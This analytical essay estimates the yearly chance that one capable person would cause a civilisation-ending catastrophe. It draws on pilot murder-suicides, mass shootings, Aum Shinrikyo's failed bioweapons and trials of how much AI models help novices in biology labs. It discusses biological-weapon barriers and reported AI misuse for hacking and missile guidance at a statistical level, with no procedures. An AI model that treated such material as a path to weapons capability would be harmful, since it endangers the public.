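The most uncertain number in Sotos's formula is P, the yearly chance that one capable person triggers a catastrophe. Studies of officials can't be used to estimate it, because leaving a parking fine unpaid is very different from trying to end civilisation. In 2017 Sotos assumed it was one in ten million. He also calculated that if a million people could engineer viruses, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk of catastrophe over ten years under 1%, which he called "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

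Case histories of people who wanted mass destruction help explain their motives. A better way to estimate how many people would want it is to count how often people who can already kill hundreds of others do so.

### Who would press the button

The philosopher Émile P. Torres uses the term "agential risk" for the danger that depends on who holds a technology. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a button that would end the world. Anyone who pressed it to make humanity extinct would have to want their own death and everyone else's. That rules out most terrorists and practically all governments. A suicide bomber, for example, usually dies so that a nation or a faith can flourish. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 killed no one else. Torres knew of no notable group that had wanted to kill everybody, including its own members.

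More people might want a disaster short of extinction than extinction itself. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts would-be destroyers by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. The size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual therefore depends on which of these aims it includes.

Revenge is the easiest motive to imagine. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, and could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if their propane bombs had not failed. Torres thinks they would have pressed a button to destroy the world, but that is a guess, since someone can hate a school without hating the world.

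Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, spent years fighting his town over zoning. In 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another for more than two hours, then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents said he had taken care not to hurt anyone. He also believed God had asked him to do it, so revenge and delusion can be hard to separate.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) describe three ideologies that could make mass destruction seem right. Some religious groups and cults believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists want to save other species by removing humans. Negative utilitarians believe that morality is about reducing suffering, and a strong version of this view seems to imply that killing everyone would be kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly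 adopted this last ideology.

Many people who hold related beliefs are harmless. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and hardly any of them have tried to bring it about sooner. Torres still expects apocalyptic movements to grow as climate change disrupts societies.

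An extortionist wants to be paid, so they have a reason not to carry out the threat. The main danger is misjudgement. Torres gives the similar example of a state that tries to win power with nuclear missiles but misjudges how many it can fire without causing a nuclear winter.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He warns against treating it as a fixed list, and compares it to the richest 1%, whose membership changes every year. He proposes that totalitarianism creates many of the residual's members, because some of its believers learn to worship death and some of its victims learn to despise humanity.

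Ćirković's main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel can't show how often this would happen. But if he is even partly right, P could rise or fall with politics while human nature stayed the same.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that, among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They are somewhat reassured that this would currently be much harder for one person than for a group. A group would need nearly all its members to share the aim, and few ideologies could persuade them to. They judge the risk of terrorists destroying humanity to be extremely low for now. Enhancement could weaken this protection, because the biologist with the automated laboratory doesn't need anyone to agree with her.

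### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are probably the best existing group to compare with enhanced people. Doctors screen them, and they often have the power to kill a hundred or more people without help. *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2023) lists six airliners that pilots deliberately crashed over 40 years, killing 572 people. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi, 2016) also reports six such cases in 60 years of records.

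The 2022 crash of China Eastern Flight 5735 now looks very likely to be a seventh case. The plane dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the dive began when somebody in the cockpit cut off the fuel to both engines. Aviation experts think that this was deliberate and that there was a struggle for the controls.

A yearly rate also requires the number of pilots. Boeing's *Pilot and Technician Outlook 2025-2044* (2025) puts the number at 315,000 in 2024, but there were far fewer in the 1980s. If the average over the 40 years was half of Boeing's figure, pilots worked about 6.3 million years in total. Seven crashes is then one per 900,000 pilot-years, so P is roughly one in a million.

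Other assumptions change this by a factor of two or three. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports a higher estimate of 382,000 commercial aviation pilots. Assuming that many pilots every year and only six crashes gives a P of one in 2.5 million. Assuming an average of 100,000 pilots and nine crashes gives one in 440,000.

The two extra crashes, both disputed, are Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, and Air India Flight 171, which crashed in 2025 after both fuel switches moved to the cut-off position. Mishra (2026) reports in *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* that investigators found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism, but this doesn't prove that anyone moved them on purpose. Even if all the counts were exact, seven cases are so few that the true rate could easily be half or twice the estimate.

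In 2021, Sotos assumed a rate of one in a million, ten times his 2017 figure. With 10,000 capable actors, that increase would reduce civilisation's median survival time from about 700 years to about 70.

Better screening might not help much. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* cites a survey in which 4.1% of airline pilots had thought about self-harm or being better off dead in the past two weeks. That would be about 13,000 of today's pilots, whereas a deliberate crash has happened about once every six years. Kenedi found that pilots who killed themselves or others often had troubles such as debt, legal problems, conflict at work, failing relationships and mental illness, but no single factor distinguished them. Werfelman (2016), in *No Clear Pattern*, also reports that researchers found no pattern of motives that would identify such pilots in advance.

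Many of these troubles can begin mid-career. A pilot who was safe when the airline hired him may not be safe 15 years later, and the same could be true of someone who passed a test before being enhanced.

A colleague in the cockpit seems to help more. In at least four of the six crashes, the pilot was probably alone at the controls. Of the other crashes, the one with the most survivors was a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, when two crew members wrestled the controls from the captain and 150 of 174 people on board lived. A court later found the captain not guilty by reason of insanity. In September 2026 a Flydubai first officer allegedly stabbed the captain in flight. Passengers overpowered the attacker, and two other pilots who happened to be on board landed the plane safely.

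### From hundreds of deaths to billions

The rate among pilots may greatly overstate how many people would end civilisation. A suicidal pilot may care very little about the passengers without wanting anyone on the ground to die. Nobody knows what fraction of the pilots who crashed an airliner would also have killed everyone on Earth, but if it were only one in a hundred, P would be about one in 100 million. The median survival time with 10,000 capable actors would then be about 7,000 years.

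The rate may also be too low. Kenedi notes that investigators seldom call a crash a suicide without overwhelming evidence, so they have probably missed some cases. And unlike a lone scientist, most pilots have a colleague beside them for nearly the whole flight.

A more serious problem is that most pilots chose the job because they wanted to fly, whereas someone might, as Sotos points out, acquire a technology specifically to end civilisation. The September 11 hijackers who flew the planes had taken flying lessons in order to attack, but the counts of pilot murder-suicides exclude them. Nobody has yet had the means to end civilisation from home, so there is no record of how many people would seek them.

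Pilots may also influence each other. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* reports that a fatal crash in the United States was about 3.7 times as likely to be a pilot's suicide in the year after September 11 as before, but this figure is based on four suicides. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* examines whether there was a similar rise after a co-pilot crashed an airliner into the Alps in 2015. Suicides made up 0.66% of fatal crashes in the United States in the next two years, up from 0.46% in the previous five, but the later figure is based on only three cases.

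Kenedi cites firmer evidence from road deaths, which rise by about 9% in the week after a well-publicised suicide. If attacks on civilisation worked the same way, a failed attack could briefly raise P for many people at once.

Finally, the pilots' rate covers only deliberate acts, while P includes accidents. Investigators attributed 24 of the 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012 to suicide, or about one in 300. Handling a virus is very different from flying a plane, so the ratio may not apply to biologists, but it would still be odd to study only people who mean harm.

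In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any ten years. The chance that at least one of them does so in that time is over 99%. The calculation is right, but the 1% is invented. If these people pressed the button only as often as pilots deliberately crash airliners, that chance would be about 0.5%. Better safety equipment could therefore matter more than better character, at least while few people have the means to cause mass destruction.

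### Shooters and nuclear staff

Mass shootings give a lower rate. The United States has about half a dozen a year, counting only attacks in public places that kill at least four people and aren't part of another crime. With about 260 million adults, that is roughly one attack a year for every 43 million adults. About a third of adults own a gun, so even if gun owners carried out every attack, the rate would be about one a year for every 14 million gun owners.

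Pilots therefore seem to commit mass murder about 15 times as often as American gun owners, although pilots are screened far more. This is probably because the act is easier for them, rather than because they are worse people. A shooter has to prepare and then kill people face to face, while a pilot alone in the cockpit only has to move the controls. If so, making mass destruction easier could raise P as well as the number of capable actors, because more of the people who already feel the urge would act on it.

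Attacks on airliners fit this explanation. Jenkins and Butterworth count 52 attempts to bomb airliners since 1980, which killed an average of 28.5 people each. The six deliberate crashes by pilots killed an average of 95. A bomber has to get a weapon past security, and many fail, whereas a pilot already controls the plane.

People who handle nuclear weapons have a power closer to that of ending civilisation. In the late 1970s the American armed forces removed about 4% of such staff from duty each year, for reasons such as drug use, poor discipline and mental illness. Most of these removals must have been for problems much milder than a willingness to use a weapon. If everyone removed would have used one, the same rate among 10,000 people able to end civilisation would probably end it within a day.

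Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without permission. If 100,000 staff a year served for 30 years without anyone doing so, the yearly chance for each of them was probably below one in a million. But rules also required at least two people to be present, and many weapons needed a code, so this record is better evidence about outside checks than about motives.

The table shows what each rate would imply for a civilisation with 10,000 capable actors.

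| Group and act | Yearly chance per person (P) | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, deliberate crash | about 1 in a million | about 70 years |
| The same, lowest and highest estimates | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 440,000 | about 170 to 30 years |
| Airline pilots, if 1 in 100 of those who crashed would kill everyone | about 1 in 100 million | about 7,000 years |
| US gun owners, mass shooting | about 1 in 14 million | about 1,000 years |
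| US adults, mass shooting | about 1 in 43 million | about 3,000 years |
| US nuclear staff, unauthorised use | probably below 1 in a million | more than 70 years |

Sotos's estimate of one in ten million is well inside this range, so it is a reasonable guess for deliberate acts. But the range is more than a hundredfold wide, and counting plane crashes more carefully would not narrow it much, because the main uncertainty is how many of the people willing to kill a crowd would also be willing to destroy civilisation.

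### What the sizes of attacks can predict

One could try to get round this problem using the death tolls of past terrorist attacks. Most attacks kill few people or none, and a very small number kill hundreds. Above about ten deaths, the tolls roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the minimum death toll divides the number of attacks that reach it by the same factor. For terrorism that factor is about 25.

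In 2013 Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this pattern to estimate that there was an 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 since 1968. So although September 11 killed about six times as many people as the next-worst attack, it was not wildly out of line with earlier terrorism. The method is useful for judging the risk of somewhat larger attacks of a familiar kind.

The power law for deaths in terrorist attacks is a poor guide to the end of civilisation. An attack that killed 15% of humanity would cause about 400,000 times as many deaths as September 11. If the power law continued that far, such an attack would be about 70 million times rarer. If an attack as deadly as September 11 happened every 50 years on average, the larger one would happen about once every 3.5 billion years.

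That result is not reassuring, because the record consists almost entirely of attacks with guns, bombs and hijacked planes, which kill people nearby. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where it is released, so past bombings can't be used to estimate how many people one could kill. The size of an attack also doesn't show what the attacker wanted, since the record would look much the same if a hundred people had wanted to kill everyone but had only rifles.

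### Whether enhancement would shrink the group

Nobody has tested whether enhancement would make people less likely to want mass destruction, and the answer probably depends on the motive.

Enhancement looks most promising for preventing accidents. Torres suggests adding cognitive enhancement to moral enhancement, because good character doesn't seem to prevent mistakes, while studies have linked higher intelligence to fewer accidents. A few months earlier, in *Agential Risks*, Torres had doubted that intelligence and error were closely connected, since humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, caused climate change and invented most of the threats to their own survival. The two views are compatible if intelligent people make fewer mistakes at any given task but take on tasks where mistakes do far more harm.

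Greater intelligence doesn't treat despair or delusion, though other treatments often work. An enhanced person could still lose a job, a marriage or a court case, the kinds of trouble Kenedi found among suicidal pilots. Some of those pilots had hidden a mental illness from their medical examiners. Enhanced people who feared that doctors would take away their abilities would also have a reason to hide one.

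Ideology might be the hardest motive to remove. Torres cites research describing the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, as well-educated men who were good with technology. Someone who has reasoned their way to the view that humanity should end may need a better argument to change their mind, but cleverer people are also better at defending bad arguments. Ćirković is more optimistic about people embittered by totalitarian rule. He thinks their opposition to it probably reflects sound moral reasoning, which should make them easier to win back.

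Enhancement's effect on how long a person must persist with a plan could be as important as its effect on motives. A pilot can act on a suicidal mood within minutes. A person who wants to create a plague has to go on wanting it for months or years, and in that time the mood may lift, a friend may notice or the project may fail. An enhanced person with an automated laboratory might finish before any of this happened.

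Suppose enhancement cured nine out of ten people who wanted mass destruction, but raised the share of the remaining tenth who carried out their plans from 1% to 50%. There would be five times as many attacks, even though only a tenth as many people wanted mass destruction.

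## How far technology has put mass killing within one person's reach

The number of attacks also depends on how hard mass killing is. An attacker has to know what to do, have the practical skill to do it, get the materials and deliver the weapon to the victims. People have often overcome one or two of these obstacles and failed at another, so a technology that removes only one may make fewer people capable of mass killing than one would expect.

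### A bomb design from open sources

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design an atomic bomb without using any secret information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that yet another country would soon have the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the team produced a complete design in about three years.

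They did not learn whether it would work until after their final briefing, when James Frank, a veteran bomb designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on roughly the scale of Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum notes that two other experts disagreed with some of the calculations, but censors have removed so much of their critique that it is hard to tell how serious the errors were.

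By the 1960s a few talented physicists could probably design a bomb from published sources. (Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the three in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.) But most of the cost of a bomb lay in making the plutonium. The experiment's estimate, in 1960s prices, was $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. An enhanced physicist might finish the design in a week but would still need the reactor and plants, unless she discovered a bomb as easy to make as the one Bostrom imagines.

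The three physicists also never built anything. Frank said most technical people thought that knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on than a set of stolen blueprints. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues but can't fully write down.

### A rich cult that failed

Tacit knowledge seems to be especially important in biology. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, had the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2012 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological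 programme had studied virology at doctoral level.

Aum tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released large quantities of the resulting material in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. The supposed toxin had no effect on mice, or on a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. When the cult sprayed its anthrax from a roof, neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

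Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would probably have failed, because its members would have struggled to grow and spread the bacteria and would almost certainly have exposed themselves first.

The cult had much more success with chemistry and killed people with the nerve agent sarin on several occasions. Danzig explained the difference in remarks reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He said a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

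Aum was also careless, and Bleek warns that later groups may do better. Aum kept trying after each failure, even though its leader came to suspect that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to make groups like his waste their time. In a passage that CNAS (2011) highlighted, Danzig and his co-authors compare dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, because many chambers prove harmless but some are loaded.

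The cult's large staff was also a limited safeguard. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out its attacks. Many workers in its weapons factories probably didn't know what they were making, so they had no reason to refuse or to warn anyone. The inner circle knew, but its members found it hard to leave because they had already taken part in serious crimes.

### An insider with everything at hand

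In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

Ivins, a government microbiologist, killed himself in 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges (CIDRAP News, 2011), so no court ever tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee concluded that the science alone could not show where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The case against Ivins therefore also depends on other evidence.

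If the official account is right, one person succeeded where a cult with thousands of members had failed. His job had given him the knowledge, practical skill and materials that Aum lacked. He still killed fewer people than many gunmen have. But anthrax doesn't normally spread from one person to another, so the low death toll is little reassurance about contagious diseases.

### The Active Site trial

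Few people have that kind of training or access. AI models might make up for the lack of training, and the best test of this so far is a randomised trial by the non-profit organisation Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.)

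The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. They gave 77 participants the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked four hours a day in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received training only in safety and in using AI models, so they had to work out for themselves which methods, equipment and materials to use.

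The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). If AI models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the result doesn't prove AI models were useless. The data are compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

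The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they tended to finish about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

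The 21 steps are less impressive than they sound, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones, so a single early lead can be counted many times. Still, a small advantage at each step could add up in a longer project. In a ten-step project, raising the chance of passing each step from 80% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from about 11% to 35%.

AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, errors that an expert might notice but a novice often can't. People with and without AI models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the opinion of AI models fell among people who had them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

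Five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks, working part-time without a teacher or an AI model. That makes the practical skills look less rare than Aum's failures suggested. But the researchers, who were testing knowledge and practical skill, supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project.

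### What forecasters had expected

Most experts thought AI models would help much more than they did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, which was still too optimistic about AI models. Perhaps people who have worked in laboratories for decades forget how hard the basics are for a beginner, though with only 17 virologists the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

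After learning the results, forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of participants given AI would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These could easily be underestimates, since AI models have often improved faster on biology tests than forecasters expected.

### On a screen and at the bench

AI models help novices far more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a right answer.)

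On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI models scored 41%, novices with only the internet 10%, and experts with only the internet 31%. The novices with AI models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The comparison was not quite fair to the experts, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Zhang and colleagues used much the same generation of AI models as Active Site, so better models can't explain the difference between the two studies. The more likely explanation is that AI models supply knowledge much more easily than practical skill. There was even an exception among the computer tasks that fits this. On a long virology problem, the researchers gave every participant the most important scientific paper, and people with AI models then did no better than people without them. (Some AI models refused to help with this task, and the researchers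 had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others.)

AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. A novice can get a worse result by asking the wrong question or trusting the wrong reply, and an AI system that did the whole task itself would avoid both mistakes.

A small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had slightly more favourable results for AI help with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with an AI model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have a lead at least that large about a quarter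 of the time by chance.

While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound. It kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The later model they used in the study no longer seemed to do this, but people complained that its answers were too long.

### Help for people who are already experts

Experts may be more useful to study than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk and will come first. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

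Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 specialists each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic project, and AI models raise this to one in a hundred. That adds 900 capable people. If AI models also gave each of a billion novices a one-in-ten-million chance, that would add only 100 more. But if the novices' chance later reached one in ten thousand, 100,000 of them would be capable. In this example, helping specialists adds more capable people at first, but helping novices could eventually add far more.

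The evidence on whether AI helps experts comes mostly from written plans. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. AI access improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic found that experts using its model Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well at planning how to reconstruct a virus as experts using the internet alone.

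In 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic released with the model, described a further trial with biologists. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks for their plans and those with only the internet earned 37%, a large and statistically significant difference. Even the best plan was not fully workable, and a better plan is still some way from a finished weapon.

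Other tests have given mixed results. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that AI models with access to tools could increasingly automate parts of laboratory work, such as designing DNA and writing protocols. In results OpenAI reported in 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts.

Nobody seems to have run a trial like Active Site's with experts. A co-author of that trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that this would be much harder because researchers would have to recruit whole teams of specialists, define success in work that nobody has done before, and supervise research that could itself be dangerous. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading AI models while it was running.

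### What people have misused AI for

Besides trials of what AI models could do for an attacker, there are records of misuse, which show what people actually try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

The hacking cases come closest to one person doing the work of many. Anthropic found that a political activist, several criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, attackers took login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They stole data and didn't kill anyone, but hacking shows how quickly a job can stop needing a team when it requires no materials or manual work.

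The weapons cases involved organised groups. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance systems for rockets and missiles. Its members used one copy of the model to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. They already had hardware and expertise of their own. They test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

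Anthropic also reported five biological cases. Two involved attempts to get help with gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes another case, in which a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. Someone planning a secret attack alone would be unlikely to apply for a grant.

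Anthropic was unsure what these researchers intended. It took the cases as evidence that hostile states are linked to significant research with both peaceful and military uses, not as a sign that attacks with Claude's help were imminent. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* also cites the American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

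The biological cases involved professional scientists, not lone novices, which is somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it published the most notable cases, not a representative sample. A careful person working alone would also be easy to mistake for a student. All five cases involved models less capable than the company's best, which it releases with tighter restrictions on biology.

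Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer says this about its current models. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI had already meaningfully raised the chance of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years.

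### How many people are capable now

The number of people who could kill 15% of humanity working alone and from scratch is probably still close to zero. Aum failed despite having money, staff and several years of effort, and the AI-assisted plans that experts wrote in 2026 still had serious flaws. The novices who succeeded in the Active Site trial used somebody else's laboratory and materials. GovAI judged that technical barriers make virus attacks by lone actors very unlikely, and that still seems right, though the AI models used in the trial are now well over a year old.

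Scientists who already work with dangerous pathogens are a more immediate concern, because their jobs remove most of the obstacles. Few of the pathogens they handle could devastate civilisation, but they would need far less help from AI than a novice to develop a more dangerous one. The organised groups capable of this are mainly states, at most a few dozen of them, and they have strong reasons not to release a disease that would also kill their own people.

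The forecasters' estimates are a rough check on these numbers. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results.

A disease that killed 15% of humanity would kill about 12,000 times as many people as that threshold, so its yearly chance must be below 0.2%. In Sotos's formula, the yearly risk is roughly E multiplied by P. If P is one in a million, which seems to be the rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash, E can be at most about 2,000. If P is one in ten million, the limit is about 20,000. Both limits are well below Sotos's count of 180,000 geneticists.

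These limits are only as reliable as the forecasts, and the forecasters disagreed widely. Before the results, a quarter of them put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. They also thought the risk would depend on how much AI models helped. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeded with AI models and only 5% without.

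### What would remove the remaining obstacles

E could grow quickly because removing an obstacle multiplies the number of people who could succeed. Suppose each of the four obstacles independently stops nine people in ten. Out of a million people, 100 could then complete the project. Removing the need for knowledge would raise this to 1,000, and removing the need for practical skill as well would raise it to 10,000. If each capable person had a yearly trigger probability of one in ten million, the median survival time would fall from about 70,000 years to 7,000 and then to 700.

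In reality the same people tend to get past several obstacles, because training provides both knowledge and skill. Most people who lack the knowledge also lack the skill, so giving them the knowledge alone doesn't get them much further. This may partly explain why AI models helped novices so much on a computer and so little in the laboratory. Removing the later obstacles could also matter more than removing the first, because by then many people will already have everything else they need.

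The table gives a rough judgement of what each technology would do.

| Obstacle | AI models and agents | Automated laboratories | Enhanced intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Already much lower for known methods | No direct effect | Much lower, including for new designs |
| Practical skill | Slightly lower so far | Mostly gone for work the machines can do | Lower, because people would learn faster |
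| Materials | Little effect | Lower if the laboratory keeps them in stock | Little effect unless the person finds a substitute |
| Delivery | Little evidence | Little effect | Depends on the weapon |

AI agents would mainly help novices know what to ask, spot wrong answers and decide what to try next, which those in the Active Site trial had to do themselves. An agent that planned the work and learned from each failure could do much of this for them, but a person or machine would still have to handle the samples.

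Automated laboratories could do the handling. Hong and colleagues say their results may not apply to AI models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The danger would depend partly on who owned the machines. A company that ran experiments for customers could inspect their orders and refuse some, much as a colleague could refuse to help, but a machine in someone's garage would provide no such check.

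Enhancement would probably improve practical skill as well as knowledge. In the Active Site trial's internet group, people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, while previous biology experience made no clear difference. The AI group showed a similar but less certain pattern. The researchers tested several traits, so this could be luck, but a far more intelligent person would probably learn laboratory work faster. They would still have to wait for cells to grow and materials to arrive.

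AI agents and automated laboratories are likely to become widespread long before anyone can greatly enhance human intelligence, since even genetic selection would take a generation. The first biologist with an automated laboratory might therefore have ordinary intelligence and leave most of the thinking to AI. Even if enhancement does make people more trustworthy, it would come too late to have that effect on her.

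## Whether power is safer with a few, with everyone, or under surveillance

If AI agents and automated laboratories spread before anyone can make people more trustworthy, companies and governments will have to decide who gets such power while people are much as they are now. They will face that decision again if enhancement becomes possible.

One option is to give the power to a few carefully chosen people. If a hundred people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time in Sotos's model is about 7,000 years. If a billion people had the same power, the median would be about two and a half days, even if each person's yearly chance of ending civilisation were ten times lower.

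But the formula covers only catastrophes, and a few people with overwhelming power could also do great harm by ruling everyone else. Nobody outside the group could retaliate, just as followers couldn't in the laboratory games where many leaders took their followers' money. Giving everyone the power would let people retaliate, but it would also give that power to the most dangerous people. A third option is to let the power spread and have states watch people closely enough to stop them misusing it.

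### Choosing the few

Nobody knows how well evidence from ordinary life, such as a record of kept promises, would predict what someone would do with overwhelming power. But even an imperfect test could help a lot if only a few people had that power.

Suppose one candidate in a thousand would use the power disastrously, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the safe candidates. If developers chose 100 people without the test, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be nearly 10%. With the test, it would be about 1%. If they chose 10,000 people using the test, the chance would be about 67%.

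Wrongly rejecting a safe candidate does little harm, because there are plenty of others, while accepting a dangerous one could be catastrophic. The test should therefore be strict, but this only helps if it rejects a larger share of dangerous candidates than of safe ones. A test that rejected 99% of both groups would be no better than choosing at random.

The result also depends on who applies. If dangerous people were ten times as common among applicants as in the general population, the chance of admitting at least one to the group of 100 would rise from about 1% to about 11%. A second test would help if it caught dangerous people the first one missed, but someone with a well-hidden wish to dominate might pass both, and neither test could stop power from changing someone later.

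Bostrom thinks screening is most useful in the first few years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Checking applicants for those jobs more closely could allow more time to prepare other defences. He expects much less from trying to improve the whole population. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from an easy means of mass destruction by only 5 or 10%.

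Bostrom argues that nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one willing person, a hundred or many thousands. Halving the number of willing people would prevent the disaster only if the number needed lay between the old total and the new one. In Sotos's model, halving the number of dangerous people would roughly halve the yearly risk, because each of them has only a small chance of acting in any year, whereas Bostrom has in mind people who would almost certainly act as soon as they could.

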